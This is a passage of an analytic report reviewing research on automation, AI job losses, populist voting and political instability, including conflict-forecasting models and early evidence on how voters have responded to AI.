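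In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed individuals in Britain, Germany and Switzerland who did routine work, meaning repetitive tasks that machines can learn to do. According to IFOW's summary of the paper, these workers turned to the populist right because they feared losing social status, not because they had become poor. In Kurer's 2017 conference paper, support for conservative and right-wing populist parties faded once workers left their routine jobs, whether they moved up or down.

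Kurer tracked the same people over time, as Fetzer did in Britain. But workers who leave a declining occupation may differ from those who stay, and he could adjust only for differences that the surveys recorded. The European robot study gives his findings some support. With exposure and values held constant, employed production workers were about three percentage points more likely than unemployed people to vote for the radical right. When Anelli and colleagues analysed only people in work, using their current occupations, the link with the radical right remained. The pattern also resembles the Nazi vote in the early 1930s, which was not concentrated among the unemployed.

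Nearby robots may make workers afraid of losing their jobs. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a Norwegian study, found that robots made workers slightly more likely to expect that a machine would replace them. In *Shrinking and shouting*, Kurer and Bruno Palier add that routine workers are numerous and have the means to take part in politics. If this fear strongly affects politics, a forecast based on the unemployment rate could miss a political reaction to AI that starts before the layoffs do, and overestimate the reaction among people who have already lost their jobs.

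Some workers gain from new technology, and their votes also affect politics. Aina Gallego and her co-authors studied the spread of computers in British workplaces. Anelli and colleagues summarise the work as showing that educated workers in industries that invested heavily in computers became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour, while those who lost out leaned towards UKIP. In the later published version, Gallego, Kurer and Nikolas Schöll also found that the winners voted more often and became more supportive of whichever party was in government. They describe the winners as a large group of ordinary workers with modest gains, who help to stabilise politics.

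A study that looks only at workers who lose from new technology can therefore exaggerate the effect on a national election. But the British result may not apply to AI, because it depends on educated workers gaining from the technology.

### Why riots in 1830 and votes in 2016

The studies do not establish that the same kind of shock leads to violence in a poor country without democracy and to protest votes in a rich one. Frey and colleagues and Anelli and colleagues measured votes, and did not test whether places with more robots had more riots. Historians also remember the Swing riots of 1830 because they were unusual. Telephone operators, telegraphers and dockworkers lost jobs to machines in the twentieth century without comparable unrest, and Caprettini and Voth call unrest caused by technological unemployment rare.

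The simplest explanation is that the threshing machine was a much bigger shock. It took the main source of winter income from the largest group of workers in most English counties and created almost no new work for them. The United States had only about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015. Threshing machines were less strongly linked to riots near manufacturing towns, which is some evidence that alternative work matters. Of the possible explanations, the availability of other work is the only one that can be tested directly with the Swing data, though without the instrument.

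The right to vote is a more popular explanation, but it is mostly conjecture. Hardly any farm labourers could vote in 1830, so comparing parishes cannot show what the vote would have changed. Frey and colleagues ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote, and concede that no experiment can answer this. People who can vote out a government may well have less reason to burn barns. But voting does not replace protest altogether, since Funke and colleagues found that demonstrations increased after financial crises even in rich democracies.

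England already had a welfare system in 1830, the Poor Laws, but it was under growing strain. Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to test how far discontent with it contributed to the riots. The evidence that supporting people who lose income can prevent a backlash comes from other cases. India's job guarantee weakened the link between bad harvests and rebellion, and *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?* (Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig, 2024) cites studies in which compensation reduced the vote against incumbents after trade shocks. An article on the LSE blogs points out that it is less clear whether money would satisfy people who fear losing status.

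Policing has also changed since 1830, when most of rural England had no professional police force and a labourer who set fire to a barn at night had a fair chance of getting away with it. Modern policing probably deters some violence, but none of these studies measures how much. Harsh punishment alone did not prevent further unrest, since the Swing riots began less than twenty years after the state crushed the Luddites.

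Unions may affect which party workers turn to more than whether they riot. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) found that union membership in 15 West European countries fell more between 2002 and 2018 in regions with greater exposure to robots, mainly because jobs moved to industries where unions were already weak. Unions have traditionally encouraged workers to vote and connected them with left-wing parties. Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he suspected the decline of unions was part of the reason distressed workers moved right. The 2025 study supports the claim that robots weaken unions, but it does not test whether weaker unions send voters to the radical right.

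## Systems that forecast conflict, coups and unrest

A study can show that robots changed how people voted, or that low coffee prices increased violence, without helping anyone predict where it will happen next. Forecasters test a model's predictions out of sample, meaning on data that wasn't used to build it, and count how many events it predicts and how many of its warnings are false. If economic shocks are a useful warning sign, adding them to a model should make its forecasts more accurate.

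### The Political Instability Task Force model

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict instability two years ahead. They counted as instability civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", which are mostly sharp moves from democracy towards authoritarian rule.

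They found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a base rate of 1.9 percent. A little over half of the episodes they could analyse began as civil wars, so a civil war began in about 1 percent of country-years. (Their threshold is looser than UCDP's definition of war, because the 1,000 deaths can build up over several years.)

Because the episodes are rare, they borrowed the case-control method from medicine. They matched each of 117 episodes with three countries in the same region that stayed stable that year. They then searched a long list of variables, measured two years before each episode, for the combination that best separated the two groups.

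The final model used only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and severe state discrimination against a minority. Regime type was by far the strongest predictor. Instability was most likely in partial democracies with factionalism, where leaders win office in competitive elections but polarised blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Their odds of instability were about 37 times those of full autocracies, though the confidence interval runs from 14 to 101.

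The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism includes low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, so the model partly uses violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest and violence to the model, the effect of regime type hardly changed. This is a reasonable answer, although its strength depends on how well those measures capture low-level violence.

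The model correctly classified 80 percent of the episodes and 82 percent of the stable cases. That sounds like a reliable warning system, but a quarter of the cases in the matched sample were heading for instability, compared with fewer than 2 percent in the real world. Recall is the share of episodes that a model catches, and precision is the share of its warnings that come true. Precision depends heavily on the base rate:

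precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a forecasting system flags 80 percent of the cases where an event occurs and wrongly flags 18 percent of the cases where none does. If events occur in 25 percent of all cases, 60 percent of its warnings are correct, but if they occur in 1.7 percent, only 7 percent are.

Goldstone and colleagues also got roughly this result when they tested the model on all eligible countries from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they re-estimated the model using only earlier data, ranked countries by risk two years ahead, and treated the top fifth as warnings.

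| | Instability began | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| All others | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model predicted 18 of the 21 episodes (86 percent). The same number of warnings assigned to country-years at random would have predicted about four, so the model did much better than chance. But only one in 14 of its warnings was correct.

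The test was also easier than it looks, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 episodes. The model put three of the four new episodes in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four episodes is a tiny sample. A later reassessment, *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in the same ten years as the test.

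### What economic data added

Goldstone and colleagues tried adding income, inequality, inflation, recession, public debt and oil exports to their model, but none was statistically significant. They concluded that political institutions, not economic conditions, matter most for predicting instability.

That conclusion goes too far, because infant mortality is largely a measure of poverty. The odds of instability were nearly seven times as high in a country at the 75th percentile of infant mortality as in one at the 25th. The results better support the narrower claim that lasting poverty helps to predict instability, but that a recession adds little to the forecast once the forecaster knows how poor a country is and how it is governed.

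Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, reached a similar result with data from 1976 to 2017, when the base rate was 2.0 percent. GDP per head was one of the best predictors on its own, but it overlaps with infant mortality. Once infant mortality was in the model, GDP added too little to be worth including. Their final model uses regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last episode.

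They also tried a standard method that selects variables automatically. It kept 11 variables on average and picked a different set each time. On data from 2000 to 2015, it did worse than the three-variable model at forecasting one year ahead and no better at two years. With so few episodes to learn from, a model with extra variables easily fits coincidences.

Ward and colleagues argued that policy advice usually relies on which variables are statistically significant and ignores how well the whole model predicts. For example, Goldstone and colleagues tested the variables from a well-known study of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin. Income per head and population were both significant predictors of instability, income strongly so, but the full set of variables classified only 71 percent of episodes correctly. The four-variable model classified 82 percent correctly on the same data.

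Some newer evidence favours economic variables. In *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026) forecast how democratic 113 countries would be, and checked whether the forecasts got worse when they removed a variable's influence. With a linear model, which assumes that a variable has the same effect everywhere, they found no direct link between GDP per head and democracy. With a more flexible model, built from small neural networks, the forecasts were worse without GDP, and the direction of the relationship changed with a country's level of development.

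So a variable can improve forecasts even if its average effect is close to zero. This fits the history of economic crises, which have brought down both dictators and democracies. But GDP per head changes slowly, and Coppedge and colleagues did not test whether a sudden fall in it improves forecasts. They also caution that a variable can be necessary for a forecast without being a cause.

### Coups and moves towards autocracy

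Andreas Beger and Michael Ward published coup forecasts for 2020 on the website Predictive Heuristics, using Powell and Thyne's list of coups. They tested their method on 2010 to 2019, which had 18 country-years with a coup attempt, or 1.2 percent of the total.

V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimates the risk that a country will drop at least one step within two years on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. Such drops happen in about 4 percent of cases. They include more than the breakdown of democracy, because a liberal democracy that becomes less liberal and an autocracy that becomes more closed can also drop a step.

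Forecasters commonly report two scores for such models. The AUC-ROC is the chance that the model ranks a random case where the event happened above a random case where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC-PR is roughly the average precision (the share of warnings that are correct) as the forecaster issues more warnings until they cover every event. Guessing gives the base rate, which is the share of all cases where the event happened.

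| Event | Lead time | Test years | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | AUC-PR from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political instability (Baillie and colleagues) | 1 year | 2000–2015 | – | 0.078 | about 0.02 |
| Coup attempt (Predictive Heuristics) | 1 year | 2010–2019 | 0.81 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
| Successful coup (Predictive Heuristics) | 1 year | 2010–2019 | 0.78 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Move towards autocracy (V-Dem) | 2 years | 2010–2019 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

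The AUC-ROC can be misleading for rare events such as coups. The coup model's score of 0.81 means that a coup attempt ranked, on average, above 81 percent of the quiet country-years. But there were almost 1,500 quiet country-years, so about 280 of them still ranked above it. That is why the model's average precision is below 5 percent, which is still four times what guessing would achieve.

V-Dem's score is much better, at 11 times the guessing rate. This may be partly because the scale has fixed cut-offs, so a country just above one needs only a small decline to count as a case. The tests may also slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because they used a 2022 version of the data, and experts who rated a country's courts for 2012 may have known what happened there in 2013.

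Neither system shows whether economic shocks improve forecasts. V-Dem includes GDP among more than 400 variables, but says its models are too complex to identify which variables drive the predictions. The only World Bank indicators Beger and Ward used were infant mortality, mobile phones and internet use.

Some newer projects forecast narrower events. *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025 2026 Technical Report* (Randahl, Leis and Gåsste, 2025) describes a system that forecasts electoral violence up to two years ahead, with World Bank development indicators among its inputs. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* (Djuve) presents monthly forecasts for four types of regime breakdown.

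Coups and civil wars can have different causes, so it makes sense to forecast them separately, but each forecast then draws on fewer past events. When Baillie and colleagues modeled each type of instability separately, the models performed poorly.

### Where violence happens and when

National data may be too coarse to capture a shock that hits particular towns. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2019), Blattman, Dube and colleagues therefore studied Colombia and Indonesia, which have some of the best local data in the developing world. They collected more than 350 variables for each Colombian municipality and more than 400 for each Indonesian subdistrict, including crop prices, weather, public spending and past violence. They used four machine-learning methods, and a weighted average of their predictions, to forecast violence one year ahead.

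The Colombian data record attacks and clashes between guerrillas, paramilitaries and government forces. The Indonesian data cover ethnic, religious, electoral and resource-related violence, which is closer to what people usually mean by unrest. About half of the Indonesian subdistricts had at least one incident in a given year.

The table shows how well the combined model predicted two outcomes. One is a hot spot, a place with at least five incidents in a year. The other is a sharp rise in violence from one year to the next, of about five incidents in Indonesia and three or four in Colombia. The precision figures are approximate because they come from applying the formula above to the reported averages.

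| | Base rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spot, Indonesia | 13% | 61% | 77% |
| Hot spot, Colombia | 8% | 44% | 63% |
| Sharp rise, Indonesia | 3% | 5% | 35% |
| Sharp rise, Colombia | 4% | 5% | 29% |

The model was good at predicting where violence would be high, but at the warning threshold that gave the highest overall accuracy, it missed about 95 percent of the sharp rises. With a much lower threshold, it caught 96 percent of the sharp rises in Indonesia but also issued warnings for about two thirds of the places that had no sharp rise.

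Blattman and colleagues then tested whether the model could predict timing alone, by having it forecast how far each place would depart from its own past average. In Indonesia, the model explained about 1 percent of the variation. In Colombia, its errors were slightly larger than if it had predicted no departure.

Economic and social data were almost as useful as a detailed record of past violence for finding hot spots, but combining the two improved the forecasts only slightly. In Indonesia, the AUC-ROC was 0.929 with the violence record alone, 0.912 with everything except past violence, and 0.935 with both. Using only whether a place had been a hot spot the year before gave 0.808. The most useful of the other variables were ones that hardly changed over time, such as rugged terrain, distance from cities, religious and ethnic mix, and the main local industries. These can help a government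 without good conflict records decide where to send its police, but they cannot show which year will be worse.

Changes in commodity prices and the weather seldom improved the forecasts and sometimes made them worse, even though Dube had found, with Vargas, that falling coffee prices increased violence in Colombia over the same years. Both results can be right. If a coffee-growing municipality normally had one guerrilla attack every two years, the 18 percent increase that Dube and Vargas found would mean 0.59 attacks a year instead of 0.5. That difference is detectable when averaged over hundreds of municipalities and many years, but it barely helps predict what will happen in one town next year.

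Price and weather shocks sometimes improved predictions in a different test, in which Blattman and colleagues trained the models on data from every year for half the places and then predicted violence in the other half. The training data therefore included the effects of the same shocks in other places. Someone forecasting next year's violence has no such data, and the next shock may be larger than any on record or of a different kind. Longer records might solve this for coffee prices, but no record includes mass job losses from AI.

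### Outbreaks in peaceful places

Forecasts that violence will continue where it is already common are often right, but governments rarely learn anything new from them. Mueller and Rauh point out in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* that it is harder to predict the start of conflict in a country that has been at peace. Conflict very rarely starts in such countries, and forecasters have no recent violence there to learn from.

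Mueller and Rauh used a statistical method to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, and then estimated the risk of conflict from how much coverage each topic received. Unlike terrain and ethnic mix, news coverage changes from month to month, so it could in principle help predict when conflict will occur. *Forecasting Scary Events* also uses monthly data from national news media, for much the same reason. It notes that researchers have predicted the presence of conflict reasonably well but have found its onset harder to predict.

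Mueller and Rauh also model how a government should act on uncertain warnings. Goldstone and colleagues' model, for example, issued 251 warnings and caught 18 episodes of instability. If acting on a correct warning prevented instability half the time, governments would have to act about 28 times to prevent one episode. Acting that often could be worthwhile for mediation or emergency food aid, but would be hard to justify for sending troops.

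Publishing forecasts before the events is the strictest way to test them, because it rules out hindsight. ViEWS, a violence early-warning system, has done this since July 2018. *ViEWS 2020* compared the system's published forecasts up to December 2019 with what happened, and judged that it had performed well relative to earlier test forecasts for 2015 to 2017. The paper also issued forecasts for each of the next three years. The comparison with earlier forecasts does not by itself show that ViEWS predicts better than simply assuming that current conflicts will continue.

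Most of these systems do not try to predict peaceful mass protest. Goldstone and colleagues exclude peaceful transitions to democracy, and the Indonesian data cover only violent incidents. This is a serious gap for rich democracies, where protest is far more common than civil war or coups. Funke and colleagues counted more than one strike, riot or demonstration per country per year even before a financial crisis, so a forecast of "some unrest" in a rich democracy next year would often come true with or without a shock. An informative forecast would have to predict how much unrest there will be compared with a normal year.

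### Rich democracies and expert judgement

Statistical models of instability are based on few cases from rich democracies. None of the 21 episodes in the test by Goldstone and colleagues happened in a rich democracy. Factional democracies are the most dangerous type in the model by Baillie and colleagues, but their data contain no rich ones. If a rich democracy became that polarised, the model would have to extrapolate from much poorer countries. Its risk estimate could be far too high, because wealth may protect a country in ways that those data can't show.

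The alternative is to ask experts. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, has asked them to estimate the probability of specific events, such as election disputes that lead to more than ten deaths. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* checks their estimates for 69 events that would be bad for democracy. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45 percent, but only 22 percent happened. In the October 2024 survey, the average was 44 percent and 11 percent happened.

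Little scores the forecasts by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25. Individual experts scored 0.20, but someone who knew only the base rate and answered 22 percent every time would have scored about 0.17. Nobody knows the exact base rate in advance, but the comparison shows how much the experts' pessimism worsened their scores.

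The experts were much better as a group at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than a 50 percent chance, only one happened. Of the 16 rated above 75 percent, 13 happened. When Little took the median forecast and corrected it for pessimism, the error fell to 0.10. That figure is probably a little too low, because he estimated the correction from the same events, and many of them are related. Still, it suggests that expert warnings about AI and democracy are useful for judging which outcomes are most likely, even though the probabilities experts give are likely to be too high.

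## How voters have responded to AI so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, so researchers cannot observe how voters would respond to it. They can only study how people vote in the places and occupations where AI has spread furthest, and the political views of people who expect AI to take jobs.

### Jobs at the end of 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The Labor Department also lowered its job figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment can stay low while hiring stalls because the workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed. Wages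 grew by 3.0 percent over the year while inflation was near 4 percent, so voters had a reason to be unhappy that need not involve AI.

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs wrote in November that a wave of AI layoffs had not arrived in 2026 and they expected displacement to have a larger impact only after 2027 (Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026)). Goldman counts 208,000 job cuts that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, mostly in a few industries such as marketing, customer service and technology (Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026)). Over a similar period, building data centres created 319,000 construction jobs, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

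Companies announced more than half of those cuts in 2026. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 from January to October, about a fifth of all announced job cuts, though only 1,265 came in October (Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026)). These counts measure displacement poorly, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and because the counts leave out people whom companies would have hired without AI.

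The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers to estimate a 19 percent employment gap between 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations and those in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), young people's employment fell 11 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and rose 10 percent in the others, so about half of the gap comes from growth in other occupations. The decline is limited to occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

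In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that the overall unemployment rate of recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This was still true when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Fewer graduates could still be finding programming jobs if those who would have become programmers are taking other work. They might resent having to settle for less.

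Among people who do lose their jobs, though, older workers may fare worse. Goldman found that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026).

*We Must Act Now*, a four-sentence July 2026 statement by economists, warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Its signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The statement shows that many experts take the risk seriously, but it is not evidence that mass displacement has begun.

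### AI hiring and the Democratic vote

The most ambitious study of AI and votes found that AI helped the American left. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared 2,715 counties between the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. They measured AI adoption by the share of job adverts that asked for AI skills:

AI shock in a county = sum over all occupations of (change in the AI share of adverts for that occupation in the county) × (the occupation's share of the county's jobs in 2009)

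If a tenth of a county's workers are in marketing, and the share of marketing job adverts that list AI skills rises from 1 to 2 percent, marketing adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 percentage points to the county's shock. A shock of that size, about one standard deviation, raised the Democratic vote share by an estimated 3.4 points (t = 5.5).

That estimate is too large to take literally. The Democrats' national vote share fell by about 3 points between the two elections, so a tiny change in job adverts would have had a bigger effect than everything else that moved voters nationally. Antoniades and colleagues also report that the Democratic margin of victory grew by only 0.5 points. In a two-party race, a gain of 3.4 points should widen the margin by almost 7, so the two results conflict unless the paper uses an unusual definition of margin.

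The shifts in this study come from each county's own job adverts, whereas the usual shift-share design uses national or global shifts. If a county is booming for any reason, its companies may hire more people with AI skills and its voters may be happier with the government. Antoniades and colleagues controlled for robots, Chinese imports, Covid-19 and many local characteristics, and a placebo test on 2016 to 2020, before most companies had adopted AI, supported their interpretation. The test makes a trend that began before 2020 a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out a local boom that began later.

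They propose two reasons for the Democratic gains. In Republican strongholds, where the effect was about 5 points, they think voters rewarded President Biden for a better local economy. Surveys give this some support, since moderates in counties with more AI hiring were less likely to report being unemployed and more likely to approve of Biden. In Democratic strongholds, where the effect was about 2 points, the share of residents with a university education grew, so part of the gain probably came from new residents.

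The 2028 election could help separate these explanations. If voters reward the party in office, AI hiring should help the Republicans, but if AI hiring attracts graduates, it should still help the Democrats. The study measures places where AI created demand for workers, so it can't show how people vote when AI takes their jobs.

### Exposed places and exposed people

Other American researchers also find more AI in Democratic areas, but don't claim that it changed anyone's vote. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) measured exposure by the tasks for which people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and gave double weight to uses in which the model does most of the work. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, although Democrats won fewer than one in five counties nationwide. Muro and colleagues attribute this to where office workers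 live. Exposure varies modestly between states, from 10 or 11 percent in states such as Nevada and Mississippi to between 13 and 17 percent in states such as Massachusetts and California.

*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of more than 17,000 American workers. At the end of 2025, 27.8 percent of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans. The gap disappeared once Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, industry and occupation.

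Education could account for most of the gap in AI use between the parties. In Bloom and Makridis's data, 57 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans had a degree, and they cite research showing that graduates use AI about twice as often as other workers. If graduates used AI exactly twice as often, and the rates for graduates and non-graduates were the same in both parties, the Democrats' overall rate of 27.8 percent would imply a rate of 23.0 percent for Republicans, almost exactly the real figure.

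Democrats and Republicans differ even less in how much they fear AI. In the same surveys, 14.1 percent of Democrats and 13.1 percent of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years. Muro and colleagues suggest that workers in Democratic areas may have more reason to worry, but so far these workers seem hardly more worried than others.

### Opposite results in Europe

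*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found that people in Western Europe in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the mainstream right, and less likely to support the left, the populist right or redistribution. Lall argues that these workers expect AI to raise their pay more than it threatens their jobs, so they see less need for the state to protect them.

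*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports the opposite for the radical right, whose support was higher in occupations more exposed to AI. It covers 26 European countries and measures exposure by how closely an occupation's tasks match the capabilities described in patents. The data come from three rounds of the European Social Survey, with interviews between 2016 and 2022. All of them took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so chatbots cannot have caused the association. It may reflect a reaction to earlier kinds of AI, or to something else about the more exposed occupations.

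The choice of measure can change which workers count as exposed to AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared seven measures and found large differences, although the measures published since 2021 agree more closely. Data on how people use Claude, for instance, suggest high exposure in social occupations such as teaching and coaching. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* also finds that models differ widely in which occupations they rate as vulnerable.

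| Study | Who or what it compares | Measure of AI | Political association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoniades and colleagues | American counties, change from 2020 to 2024 | Job adverts asking for AI skills | Democratic |
| Muro and colleagues | American counties in 2024 | Tasks for which people use Claude | Democratic |
| Bloom and Makridis | American workers, 2024–2025 | Workers' reports of using AI | Democratic, but not after controls |
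| Lall | Workers in Western Europe | Exposure of their occupation | Mainstream right; away from the left and populist right |
| *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* | Workers in 26 European countries, 2016–2022 | Match between patents and tasks | Radical right |

The countries, years and measures all differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The two European studies come closest to conflicting, because both compare occupations and reach opposite conclusions about similar parties. But people choose their occupations, and those who become accountants differ from those who become drivers in income, education and values. Unless an analysis controls for all such differences, it can't separate their effects from the effect of AI. Lall also ran experiments, which gives his explanation more support than a correlation alone would.

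Although one found gains for the right and the other for the left, Lall and Antoniades et al. both think that AI has so far benefited the workers most involved with it, as computers benefited educated British workers. The associations they found could weaken or reverse if AI began to replace these workers, so these associations are a poor guide to the politics of mass displacement.

### Fear of AI and trust in democracy

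Even if few people have lost work to AI, many may expect to. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people (37,097 in the preprint) in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think AI destroys more jobs than it creates. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the study controlled for political views and personal characteristics. But people who already distrust the government may also expect it to let AI destroy jobs.

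Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. They described AI to participants as either replacing jobs or creating them. Participants told that AI replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. An earlier experiment with 400 Americans, reported in the preprint, had similar results. Because the researchers chose which description each participant received, existing pessimism can't explain the difference between the groups.

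The effect could still be small, because with about 600 people in each group, a difference of only 0.11 standard deviations would be statistically significant. The experiments also compare a gloomy description with a hopeful one, so the difference could arise partly because the hopeful description raised trust. Showing that the gloomy one lowered trust would require a third group who read neither.

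More fundamentally, reading about job losses is different from losing a job. People's answers straight after reading a text don't show what they will think a month later, after hearing other arguments, or how they will vote. Antoniades and colleagues cite research showing that the wording of such experiments heavily affects the answers. They also note that Andrew Yang made technological unemployment the main theme of his 2020 presidential campaign and failed to win over many voters.

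Even if the effect lasts, it may not lead to unrest. The participants became less willing to engage in politics, and people who withdraw are less likely to protest or to defend democratic institutions. In AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, Andreas Raff says more research is needed on how perceptions of AI affect confidence in the political system. The study did not test the psychological mechanism.

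Opinion is also more divided than the European survey suggests. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 percent of respondents expected mainly negative economic effects, such as lower wages and fewer jobs. Another 33.5 percent thought AI would complement workers' skills, 12 percent doubted it would have much effect, and 17 percent were very uncertain. Those who expected AI to replace workers wanted to tax and regulate it, but they also wanted to restrict immigration. A politician could therefore appeal to the fear of losing work by campaigning against either AI companies or immigrants.

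### Losing a job and losing an industry

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the research. He asked workers how likely AI was to replace them over the next ten years and whether they planned to vote for a right-wing or populist party. He divided the workers into four groups by what they valued most about their job: pay, purpose, community or status. He found no significant link between the perceived threat from AI and voting intentions in any of the groups.

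This null result makes a strong association unlikely. If a fifth of workers support such parties, Jacobs's four estimates combined imply that one standard deviation more perceived threat goes with a change in that support of between −0.5 and +1.4 percentage points. An effect could still be hidden if, for example, optimistic people are both more aware of AI and less inclined to vote for populists.

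People who thought AI would replace them were more positive about its effect on politics, perhaps because many of them did not expect it to harm their industry. Among workers who valued their job mainly for its status and expected AI to replace them, 54 percent thought it would make more work available in their industry. They may have been confident of finding a better job.

Jacobs found the opposite relationship among people who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry. They were much more negative about AI's political effects, and in Britain they were more likely to say that the political and economic system is "rigged". Jacobs stresses that his results are correlations, and some people may give negative answers to every question about AI because they dislike it. But a survey whose only question is "Will AI take your job?" could miss the people who feel most threatened.

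Benefits may not fully prevent a backlash against job losses from AI, even though job guarantees and cash transfers have reduced the harm from other shocks. Most workers said they would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would refuse even 120 percent of it. The offer was hypothetical, however, and leaving by choice is different from being laid off.

### Few politicians campaign on AI job losses

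Discontent has more effect on politics when a party takes it up. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used an AI model to classify 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches about AI and work tripled, but only from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2 percent involved investment or other support for adopting AI, 21.8 percent regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent training, and 2.3 percent compensation for people who lose income.

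Radical-right parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity for the economy, much as the mainstream right did, even though the robot studies suggest that automation increases support for the radical right. The radical left was the main critic, and about nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers.

Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have lost out to AI so far to form a constituency. If so, party positions could change quickly once enough people have. The data come from parliamentary speeches, so they exclude what politicians say at rallies and online, and they end before the American midterm campaign of 2026, when AI became a much more visible issue.

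### Data centres on the ballot

The strongest public reaction in that campaign was against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Cameron cites J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures showing that voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Some candidates who had supported data centres also struggled, and people protested at the Pennsylvania Capitol in October.

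It is hard to say how much of this opposition concerned jobs, because ballots don't record voters' reasons. Cameron reports that fear of unemployment contributed, but that electricity use, water use and the cost of living were prominent issues. If people had cared only about local employment, they might have welcomed the construction jobs.

The near-unanimous result also exaggerates how hostile the country is to AI, because opponents are most likely to force a vote where they are already strong. In a February 2026 national survey that Muro and colleagues cite, 48 percent of likely voters viewed AI favourably and 46 percent unfavourably. The votes have had limited effect on construction so far. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, wrote that AI's expansion had been on the ballot and lost, but that most earlier attempts to slow it had been temporary or had made little progress.

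The votes and a demonstration at a state capitol do not amount to political instability. But the votes matter for forecasts because voters can change how fast AI spreads, a control they lack over shocks such as drought. Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek describe one scenario in which AI displaces workers on a large scale and another in which regulation and public scepticism slow it enough to keep the effects on jobs manageable. In the second scenario, an early backlash would reduce the economic shock that people fear will cause a larger backlash.

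## A worked forecast of unrest and backsliding from AI job losses

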